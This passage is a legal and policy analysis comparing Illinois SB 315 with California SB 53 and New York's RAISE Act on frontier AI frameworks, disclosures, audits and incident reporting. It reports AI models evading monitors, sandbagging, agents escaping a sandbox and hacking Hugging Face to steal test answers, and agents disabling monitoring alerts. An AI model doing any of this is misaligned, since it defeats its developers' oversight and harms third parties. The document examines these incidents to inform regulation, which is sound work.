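The Attorney General can seek a penalty when a developer fails to transmit a "compliant document", and could argue that a summary must convey the main points of what it summarises. This sentence gives a conclusion without any reasons. A court might well agree with the Attorney General, though the Act gives as little guidance on summaries as it does on frameworks.

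### One model in both channels

To illustrate how the two duties fit together, suppose a company's framework requires one assessment before extensive internal use and another before release, and the company files its summaries at the end of each quarter.

| Date in 2029 | What the company does | What IEMA-OHS receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | Tests whether the model can do a forbidden task without its monitor noticing. It succeeds in 6 of 200 trials | Nothing | Nothing |
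| 5 February | Gives the model to 400 researchers, but blocks its access to the monitoring code | Nothing | Nothing |
| 31 March | Files its quarterly summary | Summary of the February assessment | Nothing |
| 20 April | Assesses the model again before release | Nothing | Nothing |
| 14 May | Releases the model to customers | Nothing in confidence | Transparency report |
| 30 June | Files its quarterly summary | Summary of any internal-use findings from April | Nothing |

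The state first learns of the model 54 days after the researchers began to use it, and the public learns of it after 98 days. IEMA-OHS receives any summary of the April findings 47 days after the release, too late to raise questions beforehand. If the company had abandoned the model in April, the public would have received nothing. The 72-hour rule for critical safety incidents could have applied if the model had deceived the company outside a test in March.

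The transparency report of 14 May must summarise the "assessments of catastrophic risks from the frontier model" that the company made under its framework. The February assessment fits that description, because the framework required it and it concerned a catastrophic risk from this model. Read literally, the Act requires the company to publish a summary of the February assessment at release, even though the summary it sent to the state remains confidential.

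The company would probably disagree. It could point out that the Act has a separate, confidential clause for internal use, and that California's legislators created that clause to take such assessments out of public disclosure. But the literal reading does not make the confidential clause redundant, because that clause would still cover unreleased models and further assessments after a release. The literal reading is therefore better, though companies have good reason to adopt the other one until somebody challenges them.

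### What a full summary could contain

Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), a published example of a serious catastrophic risk assessment, runs to more than 60 pages. It argues that the company's summer 2025 models did not pose a significant risk of "sabotage", meaning a model's own actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

Much of the evidence comes from tests of whether a model would work against its developer and could do so without being caught. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a harmful side task while appearing to do ordinary work. Another set tests for sandbagging, or deliberately poor performance, on research tasks. Anthropic also used an automated auditor, an AI system that puts a model into many situations and looks for bad behaviour, and described an evaluation by Apollo Research, an outside organisation. Anthropic discussed how its early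 tests might have influenced the model's training. A model that has learned what the tests look like could behave well only during them.

Nobody would expect a company to send all of this to Illinois every three months. But two pages would be enough for the main points. In the invented case, a full summary of the February assessment could state that:

- the model can read and change the company's training code, but not the code of its monitor
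- it evaded the monitor in 6 of 200 trials, or 3%, compared with 1 in 200 for the previous model
- two engineers must approve every change that it makes to training code
- an outside evaluator read the records of the trials and thought that they were too easy
- the company will withdraw the model from internal use if the rate passes 10%

The evaluator's doubts and the sixfold increase each give an official good reason to call the company, and the official could ask about the 10% limit in June.

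The pilot report is narrower than the Illinois duty in one respect, because Anthropic excluded threats in which humans who intend harm play a central role. Under SB 315, an employee using an unreleased model to help build a biological weapon would be a catastrophic risk from internal use, so an assessment for Illinois should cover deliberate misuse by staff as well as deception by models.

### Should the summaries be secret?

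Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information from the public. A description of how a model evades a monitor could help someone who stole the model, and competitors would like to know what an unreleased model can do. In its October report, Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations affected, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

Keeping the summaries secret may also make them more candid. A company has a good deal of control over how many assessments it makes and what it writes about them. If the summaries were public, it could make fewer assessments and write less about them, and its lawyers would probably recommend this because people suing the company could read every summary.

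These are stronger reasons to withhold the details of an assessment than to withhold its general conclusion or the fact that a company made it. California's expert group compared AI companies with the tobacco industry, which concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer, and concluded that the public needs transparency about "companies’ internal risk assessments and research findings". A duty to send confidential summaries to an agency that did not have to read them would still have let tobacco companies conceal what they knew from the public.

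The companies' own publications also make blanket secrecy harder to defend. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. OpenAI wrote in September that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. Such tracking differs from publishing risk assessments, but it would reveal a lot about how companies use their AI systems internally.

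Allegations by California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, suggest that a legal duty to publish is needed even though the companies already publish. On 16 November 2026, Bonta announced a lawsuit against OpenAI, alleging that its experimental agents escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). According to the suit, OpenAI disclosed only 28 of at least 80 incidents (Focal News, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies*) and stonewalled state investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, OpenAI left out about two thirds of the incidents when it chose what to disclose. A confidential filing could have had the same gaps, because the company would have written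 that too.

Independent reviewers can help when the public can't see the evidence. In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers had to trust METR's judgment, but METR had seen the redacted evidence. From 2028, the yearly auditor in Illinois could do something similar by comparing the summaries with the assessments behind them.

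The General Assembly could also have required a public, redacted version of the risk assessments, as it did for frameworks and audit reports. HB 3506, the earlier Illinois bill, would have made risk assessments public. A company could then redact the method a model used to evade its monitor but still disclose that it had tested for evasion and what it concluded. Companies would probably write more cautiously if the public could read the assessments, but they can already be as cautious as they like because no specific contents are required.

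## How do the duties compare with California's SB 53?

Illinois legislators took most of Section 10 of SB 315 from one section of California's SB 53. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, Public.Law's online copy of the California text, lists the same ten framework topics in the same order and the same words, except that it refers to "subdivision (c)" where Illinois has "subsection (c)". The yearly review, the contents of the transparency report, the ban on misleading statements and the redaction rules match almost as closely. Both states give a developer that changes its framework 30 days to publish the new version, but only Illinois specifies that it must do so on its website.

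The full text of SB 53, in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), has the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 315, with the same three exclusions, and the same four kinds of critical safety incident.

Illinois copied the terms "extensively", "substantially modified" and "single incident" from SB 53, and neither law defines them. If a California court decides what one of these terms means, an Illinois court could adopt that interpretation but wouldn't have to. The two states' courts might also approach their laws differently. SB 53 requires judges to construe it liberally "to effectuate its purposes", and it opens with findings, one of which is that not all developers report consistently enough to protect the public. California's Attorney General could cite both against a company with a vague framework. The main sections of the Illinois Act contain neither,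 so the Illinois Attorney General would have to rely on the wording of the duties.

### The differences

| Point | California (SB 53) | Illinois (SB 315) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the framework duty | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2028 | A company that breaks its framework in 2027 risks a fine in California but not yet in Illinois |
| Risk summaries in transparency reports | Any format | Machine-readable | Outsiders can compare models by computer, if companies publish usable data |
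| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Developer sets it and tells Cal OES | Developer tells IEMA-OHS and the Attorney General, and IEMA-OHS must agree at least to updates | Illinois officials have some power to refuse a slow schedule |
| Yearly independent audit | None | From 1 January 2028 | An outsider checks whether the company does what it published |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to Cal OES within 15 days | Report to IEMA-OHS and the Attorney General within 72 hours | Illinois officials can learn of an incident 12 days sooner |
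| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Three violations could cost $3 million in California and $7 million in Illinois |
| Ownership statement and fee | None | Yearly, from 1 January 2027 | Illinois officials learn who owns each large developer, and the developers pay for administering the Act |
| Review of the definitions | Department of Technology must review three of them every year from 2027 | IEMA-OHS may recommend changes in its yearly report from 2029 | Officials must reconsider the thresholds in California but not in Illinois |
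| "Deploy" | Excludes access mainly for developing or evaluating the model | Also excludes access mainly for researching it | A company can let outsiders study a model in Illinois without publishing a transparency report first |
| "Frontier developer" | Someone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, and has used or "intends to use" enough computing | Someone who trains or begins to train a frontier model with enough computing | California more clearly covers a company whose training run is unfinished |

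(CSIS gives Illinois a 15-day deadline for incidents, like California's, but the signed Act gives developers 72 hours.)

Illinois's change to "deploy" has less practical effect than the wording suggests. The exclusion covers research on the model itself, such as a team's study of how the model reasons, but not a laboratory's use of the model to design proteins. In California, a company could usually reach the same result by classifying the team's study as evaluation. A company that operates in both states has to satisfy the stricter wording anyway.

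The wording of "frontier developer" could matter more for a newcomer. Suppose a company plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations, its first on that scale, and cancels it after 6 × 10^25. Under California's definition, the company was a frontier developer from the first day of training because it intended to pass the threshold. In Illinois, it could argue that no frontier model ever existed. California's definition also works better for a start-up that fine-tunes someone else's open model, because it depends on how much computing power the start-up itself used or intended to use.

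California's Department of Technology has a more demanding task than IEMA-OHS when it reviews the thresholds, because it must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply and whether outsiders can verify that a company or model is covered. Any change would need a new statute, and a change in California would have no effect in Illinois. If California raised its threshold to 10^27 operations, a model trained with 3 × 10^26 would still be a frontier model under Illinois law but not under California law.

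Two further differences favour employees and federal contractors in California. An employee there who wins a retaliation case under SB 53 can recover lawyers' fees. Once the employee shows that raising a concern contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The whistleblower section of the Illinois Act contains neither rule. It protects reports to IEMA-OHS as well as to the Attorney General, but the clause that exempts employees' reports from public records requests refers to reports "made under Section 30", which is about how the Act fits with other laws. The whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A court would probably treat this as a drafting error, but an employee deciding whether to report might not want to rely on that.

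SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. If a defence contract forbade a company to describe a model to outsiders, the company could withhold the model's internal-use summary from Cal OES. The main sections of the Illinois Act have no such exception, so the company would need another legal ground to withhold the same summary from IEMA-OHS.

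### What a company must add for Illinois

A large developer that already complies with SB 53 has a short list of additions to make from 1 January 2027:

- file an ownership statement, which for a private company must name everyone who owns 5% or more, and pay a share of the state's costs
- publish its risk summaries in a machine-readable format with each new or substantially modified model
- send its internal-use summaries to IEMA-OHS as well as Cal OES, and give any schedule of its own to the Attorney General too
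- prepare to report incidents to two Illinois offices within 72 hours
- tell its safety staff about their rights under Illinois law, including the right to report to IEMA-OHS

In 2028 the company must add a framework and an audit. The framework should take little work, because a document that covers California's ten topics also covers the ten in Illinois. The company would need to check that the commitments in it aren't limited to California. The audit is the one large new task, and the company should start preparing for it before 2028, since an auditor will want records of decisions as well as the framework.

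Illinois's incident deadline will probably lead companies to report sooner in California too. Suppose engineers learn at 9 a.m. on 1 March that an agent has escaped the company's control and injured someone. The Illinois report is due by 9 a.m. on 4 March, and the California report by 16 March. Both require practically the same facts, so the company would gain almost nothing by waiting another 12 days to report in California. It might still wait if its lawyers wanted more time to investigate, and Cal OES could not object.

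California's legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53, but the Illinois audit could help to enforce that law too. If a company uses one framework for both states and the auditor finds that it skipped a promised test, it has probably broken the law in both. The company must publish the audit report, with redactions, so California's Attorney General could read about the failure and seek a fine of up to $1 million. Illinois could seek another $1 million for the same failure, because each law's duties apply in addition to those under other laws.

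### New York's version

New York's amended RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, is based on the same Californian text. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending bill, has the same ten topics, the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same wording for "deploy" and "frontier developer" as California's law. Its framework duty begins on 1 January 2027, a year before Illinois's. It sets the same 72-hour deadline and maximum fines as Illinois. It also requires ownership statements and fees, but developers have to renew their statements only every two years unless something changes. It has no audit requirement, no rule on machine-readable summaries and no whistleblower section. A new office in the Department of Financial Services administers the law and may recommend changes to it in yearly reports from 2028.

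That office can also make rules and consider new reporting requirements, a general power that neither Cal OES nor IEMA-OHS has. The office may share internal-use summaries with other government bodies, so an official who read about a dangerous unreleased model could warn a federal agency without the legal doubts an official in Illinois would face.

New York's framework duty requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California and Illinois require it to describe how it "approaches" each one. In Illinois, a company could argue that "we apply appropriate safeguards" describes an approach, but it would have trouble arguing in New York that the same sentence is a detailed description. Since a company is likely to publish one framework for all three states, this small difference in wording could lead to more detailed disclosure in Illinois too.

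Illinois legislators seem to have used New York's law as a second model. The ownership section follows New York's almost clause by clause. It repeats New York's mistake of penalizing the operation of a "large frontier model", a term neither law defines. New York's 72-hour period can start in two ways, and the Illinois Act includes one of them in the same words: the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

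New York's text also helps explain the unclear phrase on schedules for internal-use summaries. There, a developer may use another schedule "requested by" it, communicated in writing with updates, "as appropriate, and agreed upon by the office". A request needs an answer, and the comma after "appropriate" separates the agreement from the updates, so the office clearly must approve the schedule itself. Illinois's drafters kept California's "specified" instead of "requested" and left out the comma. If the drafters meant to copy New York's rule, IEMA-OHS can refuse a yearly schedule. A company could argue that they kept "specified" on purpose, but a small copying error seems more likely. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, mistakenly describes New York's schedule rule as matching California's, under which the state has no power to refuse.

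### A national standard made by states

Several commentators think these laws set rules for the whole country. Brookings argues that SB 53 "effectively establishes a national compliance standard", because most major AI companies operate in California and are unlikely to keep different safety practices in different states. The Hill reported similar predictions when Newsom signed the bill. Will Rinehart of the conservative American Enterprise Institute told Reason magazine that any comprehensive AI regulation in California would probably have this effect, and named New York as the other state setting the baseline.

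*Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026), published by the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center, extends the argument to all three states. Dunne expects many companies to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as global companies did with the European Union's data protection law. In Dunne's view, California's law requires transparency, New York's adds incident reporting and an oversight office, and Illinois's adds the audit, together forming what "appears to be an intentionally coordinated set".

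The three state laws overlap too much for a neat division of labour. California already had incident reporting, and Illinois and New York each enacted nearly the whole Californian law again, so any one of the three would still work if the others were repealed. There is better evidence that the states coordinated. The Illinois text shows only that its drafters copied existing language, but CSIS reports that key state lawmakers coordinated their efforts and heard from many of the same companies, experts and campaign groups.

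The prediction about companies is convincing for the public duties. Once a company publishes its framework online for California, readers in Texas can see it too, and a company gains little by running weaker tests for customers in Ohio. Cooley likewise thinks a single compliance programme for California and New York is feasible if it allows for the differences. The country therefore gets a common standard for what companies publish, but the confidential filings go only to a few state offices. Officials in Ohio receive no incident reports or internal-use summaries, and the Illinois Act doesn't require IEMA-OHS to pass on the ones it receives.

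### A base for federal law

Others value the similarity mainly because Congress could make use of it. CSIS describes the states as "important test beds" and finds that the most demanding proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. It suggests that Congress could use these results as a blueprint. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say that California's experience can provide evidence for federal policy, but that policymaking should not end with SB 53.

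The three state laws are nearly identical, which makes them a poor experiment. If frameworks turn out to be vague in all three states, comparing them won't show whether a stricter duty would have worked. Congress could learn more from the laws' differences. From 2028, it could see whether an audit finds failures that companies had not disclosed, and whether New York's demand for detail produces better documents. Even that comparison will be rough, because the same few companies will be complying with all three laws.

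On 4 June 2026, eight days after the Illinois House passed SB 315, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Dunne, it would turn the states' approach into a federal system, with audits by federally licensed organisations, and override other state laws. The draft weakens the complaint that Illinois acted alone, since a member of each party was willing to propose something similar for the whole country, though the timing doesn't show that Illinois inspired the federal audit.

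CSIS also points out that a federal law built from the measures every framework shares might not be enough, because those measures are the minimum that all the interested parties could accept. For the same reason, it would be easier to pass than a stronger law.

### The patchwork argument

Critics of state regulation see the same laws as a growing burden. Thierer warned of a "patchwork of confusing and costly parochial AI policies" in testimony for the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, at the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology, accepts that states may experiment but objects when the results spread. "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment," Chilson told Reason. Some supporters of SB 53 share part of the concern. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, praised the law in The Hill but called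 federal standards "essential to avoid a patchwork".

Thierer spoke before Illinois acted, and he was discussing more than 1,000 bills covering every use of AI. Those bills could well produce conflicting rules for a company that sells hiring software or medical tools, but his remarks are weak evidence about three laws that share the same definitions and ten topics, with few additions. A company with over $500 million in revenue can track three filing deadlines. The audit will cost more, but it is one state's added duty and doesn't conflict with anything another state requires.

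Kevin Frazier argues on Notice &amp; Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, that a farmer can build separate pig pens to meet California's rules, but an AI company can't afford to train a separate frontier model for each state. He adds that a state that changes how companies train changes the model for everybody, including people who had no vote there. This is a strong objection to rules about training, but it mostly doesn't apply to SB 53 and SB 315, because neither prescribes how to train a model. A company can train one model, follow one framework that it wrote itself, and send the paperwork to each state.

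California may soon strengthen the objection. On 18 November 2026, Newsom published recommendations for a much stricter law. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says that the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards, and independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. Officials could order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement. The recommendations would also expand incident reporting. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Newsom called them a template for federal rules.

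These are only proposals. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). Newsom expects Becerra to call a special session and plans an executive order to prepare state agencies for the new laws, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Newsom to Fast-Track AI Safety Rules as California Transition Looms* (2026). California has already enacted two supporting laws. SB 813 provides for independent organisations that can assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Illinois has no such registry, so companies looking for an auditor there might well start with California's.

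If California adopts the recommendations, Illinois could stop being the strictest of the three states before its first audit. A cap on self-improvement would also apply to a company's training everywhere, which is Frazier's concern. Unless the General Assembly amended the Act, the company could still write its own safety standards in Illinois, under text that legislators copied from California's earlier law.

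## What has California's law produced so far?

Large developers have had to comply with California's SB 53 since 1 January 2026. The law requires their safety frameworks to cover the same ten topics as the Illinois law does, so California's first eleven months are the best evidence of what companies will write for Illinois. At least two companies have written new documents for SB 53, and a watchdog has twice accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules. The law's duty to report incidents did not cover the best-known AI incident of the year.

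### The new documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, before the duty began. According to Anthropic, the framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and loss of control. It also describes a tiered system for rating models against these dangers, and how the company protects its model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic posted it on a site for compliance documents, where readers could at first view the pages but not easily copy or download them. That probably counts as publishing it "clearly and conspicuously", a phrase Illinois copied from California's law, but it made the text harder to quote and compare with later versions.

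OpenAI announced its 20-page Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, almost five months after the duty began. Until then it was presumably relying on its older Preparedness Framework, since both sides argued about that document when the watchdog first complained in February.

It is harder to tell which documents other developers rely on. METR's list of published safety policies includes Meta's Frontier AI Framework, Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, xAI's Risk Management Framework and similar documents from Amazon and Nvidia, but a listing doesn't show that the company has chosen that document to comply with SB 53. The state doesn't collect frameworks either. Its portal, described on the Cal OES web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, takes only critical safety incident reports and internal-use summaries. Illinois could easily do better by adding a link to each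 company's framework to the list of large developers that IEMA-OHS has to publish anyway.

### Why two companies keep two documents

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI uses the new document as its main safety policy. Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy to set out what it thinks best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law. OpenAI calls its Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and uses the newer document to describe how its practices fit legal requirements.

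There are sensible reasons for this. The Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on a compute threshold, so it can cover a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, which falls outside SB 53. It can also define catastrophic risk differently. And a company may be more willing to try a strict rule if it won't risk a $1 million fine should the rule prove unworkable. But outsiders have to read both documents and work out which promises a court would enforce.

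The compliance document is sometimes the stronger of the two. OpenAI's has three tiers for loss of control, a danger that the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess, according to the Midas Project, the nonprofit watchdog behind both complaints (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). SB 53 may be part of the reason, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control. But OpenAI also wrote the document to satisfy the European Union's code of practice and used that code's four risk categories, so it's impossible to tell from the document how much of it resulted from California's law.

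### What the thresholds look like

In shortened form, OpenAI's tiers for cyberattacks and loss of control are:

| Tier | Cyberattacks | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives help no better than public sources, or material help with known methods of attack | Completes complex tasks less well than an expert, and deceives only in narrow situations with heavy prompting |
| 2 | Lets small groups attack on a much larger scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Matches an expert on long, complex tasks, and can reliably evade several methods of detection |
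| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out a new kind of attack from a general goal | Beats the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading control |

These descriptions are fairly concrete, unlike the "appropriate" mitigations that OpenAI promises to go with them.

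xAI used numbers instead. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that assesses AI companies, found that xAI's framework set two limits. On questions about biological and chemical weapons, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones. For loss of control, it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure.

Anyone with access to the model and the questions could check these limits, which is an advantage over the word "appropriate". But the limits are generous. A model could meet the first while answering 99 of 2,000 dangerous requests, and the second while lying in 49 of every 100 cases on MASK. A model's honesty on a test also probably does not show whether its developer could stop it from evading control, since a model could score well and still be able to disable its monitor.

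The split between two documents also matters for internal use. OpenAI's compliance framework covers internal use only for risks from models circumventing oversight, while Anthropic's more detailed promises are in its voluntary policy.

### What outside grades can measure

The institute's assessment compares companies on a series of indicators, including how a framework makes the company's risk tolerance measurable. It found no public safety framework for three companies. The assessment dates from November 2025, before SB 53 took effect and before Anthropic and OpenAI published their compliance documents. It can serve as a baseline for measuring the law's effect, but any change since then could also come from the European code or the year's incidents.

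The institute now assesses nine leading companies twice a year. The public broadcaster KQED reported in July 2026 that the institute had warned that many companies were quietly walking back their safety commitments. SB 53 does little to stop this when the commitments are in a voluntary policy.

Grades can show how much companies have written in their frameworks and how precisely, which is most of what SB 53 requires, but not whether risk has fallen. To judge that, a grader would need to know what the companies did with their models, and the frameworks don't contain that information. For example, a grader who looks for numerical thresholds will find two in xAI's framework, and another company could improve its grade by adding an equally lenient one without making its models any safer.

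### The first complaint

The Midas Project first accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 in February 2026, less than six weeks after the law took effect. The complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a newly released coding model and the first model that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework called for special safeguards against a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026).

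OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only for a model that combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. Its tests and experts had found no long-range autonomy in the model. But OpenAI has said it has no definitive way to assess this ability and relies on tests it believes are good proxies.

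Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, read the documents and thought the wording was clear. The Midas Project pointed out that an older, less capable OpenAI model had already led the benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

That last argument seems right. OpenAI was free to rewrite its framework, so it could easily have fixed a rule that didn't express what it meant. OpenAI's reading also made the safeguards depend on an ability the company couldn't measure directly, which is uncomfortable. Still, a judge might hesitate to fine a company for following a plausible reading of an unclear sentence, even if the company wrote it.

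The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It has not announced any penalty over the release. Starting in 2028, the auditor in Illinois would have to take a position on a dispute like this, and the company would have to publish at least a redacted version of the audit report.

In May, OpenAI named the Frontier Governance Framework as its Californian framework. The new document leaves out the disputed rule and has no special safeguards that start automatically at a given level of cybersecurity risk. A complaint like the one in February would now be much harder to make.

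### The second complaint

In September 2026, the Midas Project alleged at least three violations involving the new document, because OpenAI had published no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards for these models didn't mention the tiers and had no sections on the framework's four risk categories. OpenAI did publish assessments under its Preparedness Framework, in which it rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks.

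OpenAI again said it was "confident" that it had complied. It repeated that its approach was based on the Preparedness Framework, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements.

In its framework, OpenAI writes that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and reviews the tiers when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk. This is looser than Forlini's description of the framework as promising to assign every new model a tier in each category, with different mitigations for each tier. OpenAI doesn't promise to publish the tier itself, but it writes that it publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports when it launches a model.

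This looser reading still leaves questions about OpenAI's compliance. If its staff reviewed the tiers and privately put Astra in tier 2 for loss of control, they would have followed the framework. But SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise in its transparency report the risk assessments it made under its framework, and their results, so leaving this one out would break that duty. If the staff never considered the tiers, there was no assessment to leave out, but OpenAI would have to argue that using the tiers was not "appropriate and practicable" for its most powerful model.

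OpenAI has a good answer to the complaint on cyberattacks. It published a "critical" rating for Astra, and that rating describes much the same ability as tier 3, so readers lost little except the label. The complaint is also fairly weak on harmful manipulation. OpenAI warns in its framework that monitoring a model after release may handle these risks better than testing it beforehand, and most of them fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The complaint is harder to answer on loss of control because the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess it, so OpenAI has no results under that framework to offer instead.

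If the Attorney General proved that each of the three releases was a single violation, fines could reach $3 million. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, has said the law requires very little: "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it."

Both complaints came from people comparing public documents, so publication did let outsiders check OpenAI's promises against its releases. They could do so because the promises were about published assessments or safeguards that a system card would mention. They couldn't have checked a promise about how a safety committee weighs evidence.

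### The breach that OpenAI didn't have to report

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test, apparently to steal the answers. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board and used it to coordinate, and that 700 of them joined the attack. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

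At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators.

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident clearly don't apply, because they require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A commentary by LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, focuses on this fourth kind.

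The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but they did so with a previously unknown software flaw and stolen credentials, and it isn't obvious that this deceived OpenAI rather than Hugging Face. They were in an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed it to test hacking, and nobody had asked them to leave the test environment. Whether the attack showed a materially increased risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage is a matter of judgment. LawAI accepts that the breach may meet some of these conditions but doubts that it meets them all. Like Singer and Phillips-Robins, it criticises the high threshold for harm, and it adds that reporting an incident imposes little burden.

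Illinois copied all four of California's categories, so an identical breach there would probably not be reportable either, and the state's 72-hour deadline would not apply.

OpenAI reported a case in October that fits the fourth category better. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This happened in ordinary internal use, so OpenAI couldn't rely on the exclusion for evaluations. Someone would still have to show deception and an increased catastrophic risk. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, so the public can't check whether OpenAI filed one.

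The framework duty wasn't much use against the July breach either. OpenAI's compliance framework, which was less than two months old when the company announced the breach, states in a list of security measures, "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." This means that models run in an isolated environment and can't freely connect to the outside world. OpenAI had a sandbox, but the agents escaped from it. A company that promises to have a safeguard has arguably kept its promise even if the safeguard fails, so the sentence would be a weak basis for a fine. It would be different if OpenAI had promised to test the sandbox against each new model first.

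The framework may still have helped, since nobody knows how often agents would have escaped without it. But OpenAI's most costly precaution that summer, pausing some of its training in August, followed from a threshold in its voluntary Preparedness Framework.

The breach changed the politics. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). Senator Wiener said that Newsom should have signed the earlier and broader SB 1047. CalMatters reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) that Newsom ordered state agencies in September to develop new safety plans, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. He published stronger proposals in November.

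### The Attorney General's lawsuit

In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach, and at the end of that month he served a subpoena on OpenAI. According to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), his office was also monitoring whether the AI industry in general was complying with California law. The lawsuit followed on 16 November.

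California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older laws. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta alleges violations of the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and asks the court to end a public nuisance. None of the reports by Xinhua, Boone and Johnson mentions a claim under SB 53. SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because a practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it violates another statute.

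The choice of defendants offers a small hint. Bonta is suing the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, whereas OpenAI's compliance framework assigns SB 53 compliance to another company, OpenAI OpCo LLC. This is weak evidence, since plaintiffs often sue parent companies.

The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 escapes as 80 violations by both defendants, the total would be:

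80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That is less than the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53. The court could reach a much larger figure by counting every customer OpenAI misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and he is asking for a court order requiring it to change its practices. For a company of OpenAI's size, that order could matter more than any of these sums.

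OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and engaged constructively with the Attorney General. The complaint, as Johnson describes it, alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

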